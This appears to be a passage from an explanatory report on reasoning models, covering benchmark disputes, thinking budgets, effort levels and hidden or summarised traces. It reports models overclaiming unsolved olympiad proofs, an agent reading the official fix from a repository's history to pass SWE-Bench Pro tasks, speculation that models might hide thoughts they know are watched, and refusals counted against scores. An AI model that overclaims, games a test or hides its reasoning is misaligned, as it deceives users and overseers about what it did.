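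The released o3 also scored much lower in ARC Prize's retest. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% and 87.5% for the December model. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got about 30 of those right (82%), so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The tasks it finished first also tended to be easier, and ARC Prize rightly kept the result off its leaderboard.

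Several things had changed between December and April, and they differed between the two tests.

| Possible cause | ARC-AGI-1 | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI confirmed a different one | The same change applies |
| Computation | Less than in December | Probably less |
| Training on the test's own tasks | December model only | OpenAI had agreed not to |
| Problem set | 100 tasks both times | 180 problems, then 290 |

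Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used more computation, better software around the model, or the older set of problems. The problem set probably can't explain the whole drop from 25% to 10%. A score of 25% on the older 180 problems is 45 right answers. If the newer set of 290 included all the old problems, those 45 answers alone would give a score of 15.5%.

The released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, used less computation and had not been trained on ARC tasks, so the separate effects of these changes on its ARC-AGI-1 score can't be determined. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and enabled it to read images. Its score of 53% was still well above o1's, so o3 was a real advance. But customers in April could not buy the model OpenAI had advertised in December.

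### Right answers without proofs

AIME and FrontierMath check final answers, and so did most of the reinforcement learning that produced these models. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that were good at finding answers could also write proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the exam, before the problems could have entered training data. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced olympiad mathematicians marked each proof out of seven points, as in the competition.

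Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points. Every other model in the study earned less than 5%, including R1, which had solved 79.8% of AIME problems. The models skipped difficult steps as if they were obvious, or tried a few small cases and assumed the pattern held. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem. When language models marked the proofs, they gave up to 20 times as many points as the human markers did.

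The study covered only six problems, and its results were soon out of date. In May 2025 Google reported 49.4% on the same exam for Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that uses more computation. The problems were public by then, so the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with new problems, was a better test. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold. They worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

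Public models did much worse. MathArena, a testing project from Petrov's laboratory, found that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze, even though it generated 32 solutions to each problem and selected the one it rated highest. Petrov and colleagues had been right about the models of early 2025, but their weakness was not a lasting limit of reasoning models.

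### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a broader criticism in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time, and compared some of the models with versions that answered without a long trace. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

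The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens, but the reasoning models led on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple team concluded that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving skills that carry over to harder cases.

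Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus. His objection to the River Crossing results is decisive. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that long solutions did not fit within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, the models did well.

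The output limit explains less than Lawsen suggested. The models were already failing at ten discs, which need 1,023 moves. At ten tokens per move, that is roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. A small, steady error rate is a better explanation. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes a seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time ($0.99^{127}$) and a ten-disc puzzle 0.003% of the time ($0.99^{1023}$). On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move is the same.

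That doesn't explain the shorter traces. A model that stops reasoning early on hard problems has a real weakness, though further training might fix it. The Apple experiments mainly measured how reliably models carry out long procedures without writing code. A person would also make mistakes over a thousand moves, and would probably write a program if allowed to.

### Scores in late 2026

By late 2026 the best models had come close to full marks on several tests that o3 had done poorly on. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored below 3%, and the winning entry in the 2025 public competition scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

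Scores rose similarly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many disciplines. The best model scored 8% in the paper that Phan and colleagues published with the test in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 used tools, unlike the models of early 2025. But tools probably account for only a small part of the rise. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution.

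Scores on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, are also close to the maximum. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%. By then, models had also solved open problems. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, with settling the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, and Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The main worry about FrontierMath, that a company could have the solutions in advance, doesn't apply to open problems. But a list of solved problems can't replace a score, because it doesn't show how many others the model tried and failed to solve.

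In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, which uses 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. The team had first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, instead tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

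This stricter measure requires a model to succeed on all $k$ tries, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of succeeding every time is $p^k$. With $p = 0.97$ and five tries, pass@k is almost exactly 100%, but the chance of five correct answers is 86%. Pass@k is enough for a mathematician who can check many attempted proofs to find one that works, but someone who lets a model process invoices unsupervised needs the stricter measure.

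### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. At each turn the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of possible actions, and it has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model uses on each level with a human baseline. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people did. The best verified score on ARC Prize's private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July.

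These low scores were due in large part to the harness, the software that passes each grid to the model and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's reasoning trace after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the trace and replaced the deleted history with summaries.

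A third group, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The model writes a program that imitates the game, tests it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
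| Zeng and colleagues' | 95.35% |

All three scores come from the same model on the same 25 games. But when the model first scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran that game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while a "provider adapter" preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Astra's standard-harness score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including none, so keeping earlier reasoning mattered more than doing a lot of new reasoning at each move.

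The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. In the December results Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. The standard harness tests models under identical conditions, but the adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use its models, and its score better indicates what the product can do.

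### Questions to ask of a score

**How many attempts did the model get, and how was one chosen?** A score may count the first attempt, the most common answer, the best attempt, or only problems solved on every attempt. Software or a second model that picks the best attempt is part of the system being tested. A user would not get the same result if the choice depends on the answer key or the test's own score, as it did with OpenAI's 10,000 submissions per problem at the 2024 programming olympiad.

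A model with web search can look up the answer to a benchmark question instead of reasoning it out. For the Humanity's Last Exam run with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model check every transcript for signs of copied answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Without such checks, a score achieved with web access is hard to interpret.

A benchmark score may depend on more computation than a customer can buy. OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra states that its scores are the highest the model reached at any reasoning setting. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a draft of the post listed 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, matching ARC Prize's result at the maximum setting, but the published version listed 99.99%, close to the 99.9% at the high setting. On a cybersecurity test, the published score for GPT-5.6 Sol rose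 from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI then said the higher figure came from a reasoning level it did not sell.

Benchmark scores can mislead if the model or its maker has already seen the test. Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, which made its scores on that benchmark unreliable. Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect, and Chollet and colleagues warn of new forms of contamination that can occur even when a model hasn't seen the exact questions. The best protection is to use problems written after the model's training finished, as long as the company being tested does not own them.

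Forlini found that OpenAI changed several figures in the Astra post within hours of publishing it, and kept changing some afterwards. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI described the changes as corrections and said most tests vary by a few points between runs. That is plausible, and some changes favoured Anthropic. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders could not judge how much variation to expect.

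Independent results also depend on how testers handle refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam because of Anthropic's safety rules. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, it ranked at or near the top in tests where an older Claude model answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

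## Thinking budgets, effort settings and hybrid models, 2025 to 2026

Companies now let customers choose how hard a model reasons and charge them for the tokens it uses. QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 had no such setting and reasoned at length about almost everything, so DeepSeek and OpenAI each kept a second, ordinary model for quick answers. From February 2025, companies began to combine the two kinds of model in hybrids, which can answer with or without a trace, and to give users some control over the trace's length.

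### Thirteen answers to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3. It reached 5 after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total, solving the problem 13 times. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. Six of the 13 solutions repeated an earlier approach.

The researchers called this overthinking. They measured how much of a response a model had written when it first reached the right answer:

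$$\xi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\,\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\hat T_i$ is its length up to the first right answer. The factor $\sigma_i$ is 1 if the response contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, the result is 39/901, or 4.3%. R1 averaged 45.9% on ASDiv, a set of elementary-school word problems, and 51.0% on MATH-500.

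The measure is a little harsh, because a model has no guarantee that its first answer is right, and checking a doubtful answer is worth some tokens. A comparison with an ordinary model better shows where the extra tokens help. R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama-3.3-70B on both ASDiv and MATH-500. It scored 97.1% to Llama's 95.6% on ASDiv, and 96.4% to Llama's 75.4% on MATH-500. The models differ in other ways, so the trace may not account for the whole 21-point gap. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) points out that overthinking can even lower accuracy, because a model sometimes abandons a right answer for a wrong one.

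Chen and colleagues then trained QwQ-32B-Preview on shortened versions of its own correct answers. This cut its output on MATH-500 by 48.6% without reducing its accuracy. Like Kimi k1.5's length penalty, the method shortens the model's output through training but gives the user no control over the length.

### A token budget for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model, on 24 February 2025. Users could switch "extended thinking" on or off, and developers could set a thinking budget in tokens. An example in Anthropic's developer guide, *Extended thinking*, limits the whole output to 16,000 tokens and budgets 10,000 of them for the trace, which leaves at least 6,000 for the answer.

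Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) said developers would have precise control over the thinking budget, but that the model generally used less than its full budget. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a newsletter article, calls the budget a rough target and gives its maximum as 128,000 tokens. Claude's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, as o1's had. Anthropic did not disclose how it trained the model to work both with and without extended thinking.

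### How Qwen3 learned two modes

Qwen did publish its method, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It released the Qwen3 models in April 2025 and trained the two main ones, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** Qwen collected maths, programming, logic and science problems with checkable answers. It dropped those that an ordinary Qwen2.5 model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote responses to the rest, and Qwen removed wrong answers, repetition, obvious guesses and mixed languages. It kept this stage short to leave more room for improvement in the next one.
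2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** Qwen used GRPO on only 3,995 problems. The larger model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.
3. **Fusion of the two modes.** Qwen fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without traces. The stage 2 model wrote the traces itself, so that the new examples wouldn't damage its reasoning.
4. **General reinforcement learning.** Qwen trained the model on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and switching modes on request.

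In stage 3, the model learned to respond to the flags "/think" and "/no_think" in a user's message, and to follow the last one if a conversation contained several. Training examples without reasoning contained an empty thinking block, so a developer can turn reasoning off by starting the model's response with an empty block. The model then continues as if it had finished thinking. On Qwen's test of mode switching, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 after stage 3 and 98.9 after stage 4.

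Qwen trained its smaller models by distillation. They first imitated responses from larger Qwen3 models in both modes. Each small model then wrote its own responses, and training moved its probability for each next token closer to the larger model's. Qwen compared this second step with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through the first:

| Training added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPU-hours |
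|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| Distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Only distillation raised pass@64, which matches the pattern that Yue and colleagues had reported a month earlier.

### What fusion cost, and why Qwen reversed it

Qwen tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages.

| Test | Stage 2 | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 4, no thinking |
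|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |

The last two stages made the model a better assistant but slightly worse at maths and programming. Qwen suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss for the sake of versatility. Turning thinking off lowered the model's score by 50 points on AIME but by only one point on Arena-Hard (last column), which is why having two modes was useful.

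In July 2025 Qwen abandoned hybrid models and released separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, saying that training them separately would give the best quality. The table only modestly supports this decision. The total loss on AIME was 2.4 points, and some of it came from general training that a separate thinking model would probably need too.

A month later, DeepSeek did the opposite and combined its V3 and R1 lines in DeepSeek-V3.1, a single model with two modes. DeepSeek said the thinking mode matched the quality of the latest R1 while responding faster. Qwen later dropped its separation too, and its Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models have a thinking switch again, according to *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of models that read images and video.

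### Cutting a trace short

To enforce a budget on Qwen3, software counts the tokens in the trace and stops the model at the limit. It then adds a sentence in the model's voice, saying that the user's time is limited and "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now", followed by the marker that closes the thinking block. The model then writes an answer from its reasoning so far. s1 had shortened traces in a similar way. Qwen had not trained the model on interrupted traces, and believed that it could answer from a partial trace because it had learned to answer with both full and empty ones.

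A plain limit on output works much less well, because the trace can use up all the space before the model answers. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured this with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K's grade-school problems, using a single limit that covered both the trace and the answer.

| Output limit | Questions | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 120 | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 1,024 tokens | 60 | 88.3% | 98.3% |
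| 2,048 tokens | 40 | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Each row uses different questions, which probably explains why the score without thinking is lower in the last row. At 2,048 tokens the two modes were equally accurate, but thinking used about four times as many tokens.

Harder tasks can need far more thinking tokens. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on 216 rounds of a bomb-defusal game for teams of models. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of rounds with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. The capped teams ran out of time less often than those with thinking off (41 rounds against 75) but took more wrong actions (109 against 97).

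Setting a thinking budget of zero can make a model less accurate than turning thinking off. In *S1Arena-MM*, Qwen3.8-27B and several Google models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate when the prompt asked them to think but the software allowed no thinking tokens than when thinking was turned off.

Some small models need a thinking budget because they may otherwise never stop reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that kept reasoning until they ran out of space. The Mellum2 team forced them to answer after 32,000 tokens and suspected that the smallest models had received too little reinforcement learning, which would fit Qwen's decision to train its small Qwen3 models by distillation.

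### Effort levels

A thinking budget is a limit that software imposes on the model, often without including it in the model's input, whereas an effort level is an instruction that the model has learned to follow. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one simple version of effort levels. OpenAI trained these two open-weight models, released in August 2025, to reason at a low, medium or high level. A developer chooses a level by writing, for example, "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. OpenAI did not explain how it trained the models to distinguish the levels.

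| gpt-oss-120b, without tools | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Higher effort raised scores far more on competition maths than on general knowledge, and sometimes lowered them. The smaller model's score on a test of airline customer service fell from 42.6% at medium effort to 38.0% at high.

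*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the smaller model at low and high effort on 160 problems. On the third of the problems that people found hardest, high effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2%. On the easiest third, it gave no significant advantage.

### The GPT-5 router

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a router in ChatGPT that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router considered the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and any explicit wish such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the aim was to spare users from having to pick the right model themselves. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the router's design.

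A router avoids the compromises of training one model for two modes, but it has to estimate a problem's difficulty before either model has worked on it. The length of a question doesn't reliably show how hard it is. A model that controls its own reasoning can start on a problem and keep going if it turns out to be harder than it seemed.

### Models that decide for themselves

Anthropic moved from token budgets to what it calls adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. It deprecated budgets on Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject them, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. Developers can still turn thinking off on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but not on Claude Fable 5 or 5.1.

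Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the effort level, which ranges from low to max, as soft guidance for the model. At low effort Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At max there is no limit on the length of its reasoning, but a trace is still not guaranteed for every request. The only firm limit is on total output, which includes both the trace and the answer. On Claude Opus 4.5, effort also affected answer length and tool use, according to LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter*.

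Anthropic's software writes the effort level into the prompt, much as a gpt-oss developer does by hand. Changing the level mid-conversation therefore changes the beginning of the text, so the service cannot reuse its stored work on what follows. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low made it reprocess 3,546 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 models avoid this by adding the new level at the current point in the conversation, and Anthropic is testing a similar feature.

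### When more effort is wasted

Users usually can't tell whether they needed the effort they paid for. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels on eight models, using two question sets and two tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of programming tasks it solved at every level rose from $0.27 to $1.24. It reasoned more at each step and took more steps, an average of 28.4 instead of 14.7.

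Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off because it reread the growing record of its work at every step.

Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra high on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each agent task only once per level, and a repeated experiment suggested that such reversals happened about as often as they would by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that extra effort does harm, but it does mean that the top setting doesn't guarantee success on a particular task.

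Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding the answer instead of working it out. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the project's version history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. With the history removed and web access restricted, the model's success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

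Models were also poor at choosing an effort level from a task's description, which is essentially a router's job. Starting at the lowest level and raising it only after a failed check worked better. This matched or beat the top setting on every model and test, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. But it requires a reliable way to check the result, such as the software tests a programmer may have, and someone asking for legal advice probably has no such check.

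### Reasoning between tool calls

Agents complicated the control of reasoning because they reason many times during one task. In a tool call, a model writes a request, such as a web search or a command, and other software carries it out. o1-preview had no tools at launch. OpenAI trained o3, released in April 2025, to use tools as part of its reasoning, so it could search, read the results and change its plan before answering. OpenAI used similar methods for gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, could also reason between tool calls. In November 2025, Moonshot said Kimi K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help.

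The model reasons, writes a tool call and stops. The software runs the tool and sends the conversation back with the result added. The model has only the text it is sent to work from. Suppose it is looking for a bug, has ruled out two causes and opens a file to check a third. If the software deletes the trace, the model has the file but no record of why it opened it or what it ruled out, and may investigate the first two causes again. Anthropic therefore tells developers to send thinking blocks back unchanged during tool use. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much deleting the trace can hurt performance, since the standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move.

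Earlier traces are less useful in ordinary conversation, because each answer already contains the result of its reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to remove gpt-oss's traces from past turns. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, keeps its reasoning while only tool results are coming in and discards it when the user sends a new message.

Keeping earlier reasoning in context costs money because the model rereads it on every call. An agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each of 30 calls writes 15,000 tokens in total, but rereads 217,500 tokens as input. Caching makes most of that input cheaper, and Claude often skips reasoning when a request only delivers a tool's result. GPT-6 can continue reasoning while a slow tool is still running, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

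### Settings in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, named effort levels had largely replaced token budgets. Google switched from a number of tokens in Gemini 2.5 to a level in Gemini 3, according to Docker's July listing. Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash at several official effort levels.

| Model | Effort levels | Default | Can developers turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Low to max | High | No |
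| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low to max | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low to max | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | None to max | Medium | Yes |
| Gemini 3 | Minimal to high | Depends on the model | No "off" level |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Set by a line in the prompt | – | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their default settings. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 reasoned at medium effort by default, and GPT-5.1 did not reason by default. GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra default to medium again. Anthropic left thinking off by default through Claude Opus 4.8 and turned it on by default starting with Claude 5. The model comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists thinking as "always on" for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, although these models may answer a simple request without a trace.

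## What users and developers see: raw traces, summaries and encrypted blocks, 2024 to 2026

A developer who raises the effort level pays for a longer trace but usually can't read it. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withheld raw traces and offered summaries on request. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can read the full trace.

### How software separates the trace from the answer

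A reasoning model writes its trace and its answer as one stream of tokens, separated by markers. QwQ-32B puts its trace between an opening and a closing tag, and the answer follows. A program called a parser splits the text at the tags and puts the trace and the answer in separate fields. A chat window can then collapse the trace or leave it out.

The chat template joins the messages of a conversation into the text that the model reads and marks who wrote each one. QwQ-32B's template also adds the thinking block's opening tag at the end of this text, so the model starts writing inside the block. Qwen recommends this because the model may otherwise leave the block empty, which can make its answers worse.

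The opening tag then belongs to the prompt and may be missing from the output, so a parser has to treat everything before the closing tag as the trace. If a token limit stops the model while it is still reasoning, the closing tag is missing too, and a parser that doesn't check for this could show the user an unfinished trace as the answer. When the user sends another message, the template includes QwQ-32B's earlier answers but omits the reasoning behind them.

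OpenAI's gpt-oss models label each message they write with one of three channels:

- **analysis** holds the trace;
- **commentary** holds tool calls, and sometimes a short note telling the user which tools the model is about to use;
- **final** holds the answer.

OpenAI's guide to handling the raw trace, *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*, explains which messages software should keep. If a user asks whether to take an umbrella, for example, the model reasons in the analysis channel, then calls a weather service. The software must keep that reasoning when it sends the forecast back to the model, because the model hasn't finished the task. Once the model has answered in the final channel, the software drops the analysis messages before the next question, though it can keep the tool call.

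OpenAI's older developer interface had no official format for returning raw traces, because OpenAI's hosted models did not provide them. OpenAI asked companies that host gpt-oss to follow a convention from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The trace is returned in a field called "reasoning" unless the developer asks to exclude it.

Mistakes in a chat template can be hard to notice. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on gpt-oss-120b's download page, a developer lists places where the template differed from OpenAI's specification, mostly in how it handled tool calls.

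### From raw traces back to summaries

Anyone could read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for free, which put pressure on OpenAI's policy of hiding the trace. In early February 2025, less than three weeks after R1's release, OpenAI began showing fuller summaries for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, as Jackson reported in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (2025).

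According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI said users had found that such explanations helped them make decisions and trust the answers. It said the raw trace would stay hidden because it was "hard to understand". This was a weaker reason than the two OpenAI had given in 2024, monitoring and competitive advantage, since readers can skip what they don't understand. Some users complained that they still weren't getting the real trace, and others joked that OpenAI was copying DeepSeek.

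Anthropic went further on 24 February, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw trace visible. It gave three reasons: users could check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answers, and the traces were interesting to read. Anthropic had not trained the trace to have Claude's usual personality, so it warned that the text might seem detached and contain wrong or half-formed ideas.

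Anthropic also warned that attackers could study the trace to find ways around the model's safety training. More speculatively, it said, a model that learned during training that people would see its thoughts might start to hide some of them. In rare cases, when a trace touched on subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks, Anthropic encrypted the rest of it and told the user it was unavailable. Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and said it would reconsider the policy for later models.

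Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in the same month. Its app showed the model's reasoning, but Musk said xAI had obscured some of it to make the model harder to copy.

Google and Anthropic both restricted access to raw traces in May 2025. Google had already removed them from its API but still showed them in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. On the day of its I/O developer conference, it replaced them there with summaries. Developers, who had used the traces to find where Gemini misread a prompt, protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. One user complained of losing something that almost no other company offered.

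Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in the thread that very few users of the Gemini app read the traces, although he gave no figure. Some developers thought the summaries had made Gemini worse, but Kilpatrick said the model still reasoned in full and was summarized afterwards. He accepted that developers had good uses for raw traces and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He expected raw traces to become a critical requirement as models did more of their work while reasoning. In another reply, Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. In September 2026, Google's documentation still listed only summaries.

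Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4, three months after it had made the raw trace visible. At first, according to Anthropic, a smaller model condensed only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and the rest were short enough to show in full. Developers who needed every raw trace could ask Anthropic's sales team for access.

Anthropic's API later became much more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide from November 2026, the text in a thinking block is never the raw trace, whatever the display setting. Even the summary is now off by default on newer models. *Building with extended thinking*, another Anthropic guide, already listed this default for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the summary is that the answer can start to appear sooner. This may well suit programs that never display the reasoning, but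 it doesn't explain why developers can't have the raw trace.

### What a summary leaves out

Anthropic summarizes the thinking trace with a different model from the one the developer called. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so a bad summary can mislead the reader but can't affect the answer.

For o3-mini, OpenAI described a step that removed unsafe content, simplified complex ideas and translated the result for people who did not use English. Each of these changes can help an ordinary reader but can also remove what a developer is looking for. For example, if a model misread one word of the instructions, a simplified account may include the mistaken conclusion but omit the misreading that caused it.

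Summaries can also be long without being informative. In an example in its developer guide, OpenAI asks a model for the capital of France. The summary uses more than 70 words to describe a plan for a brief answer that might mention the city's charm. The actual answer is six words long and doesn't mention it.

That summary uses "I" throughout, as if the model were thinking aloud, so a reader could easily mistake it for the trace. McCanna discovered the difference while looking through the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that the log contained a 600-character encrypted string instead of readable reasoning. "Not authentic" is a little harsh, since Anthropic documents the text as a summary, but people who haven't read the documentation are unlikely to know that.

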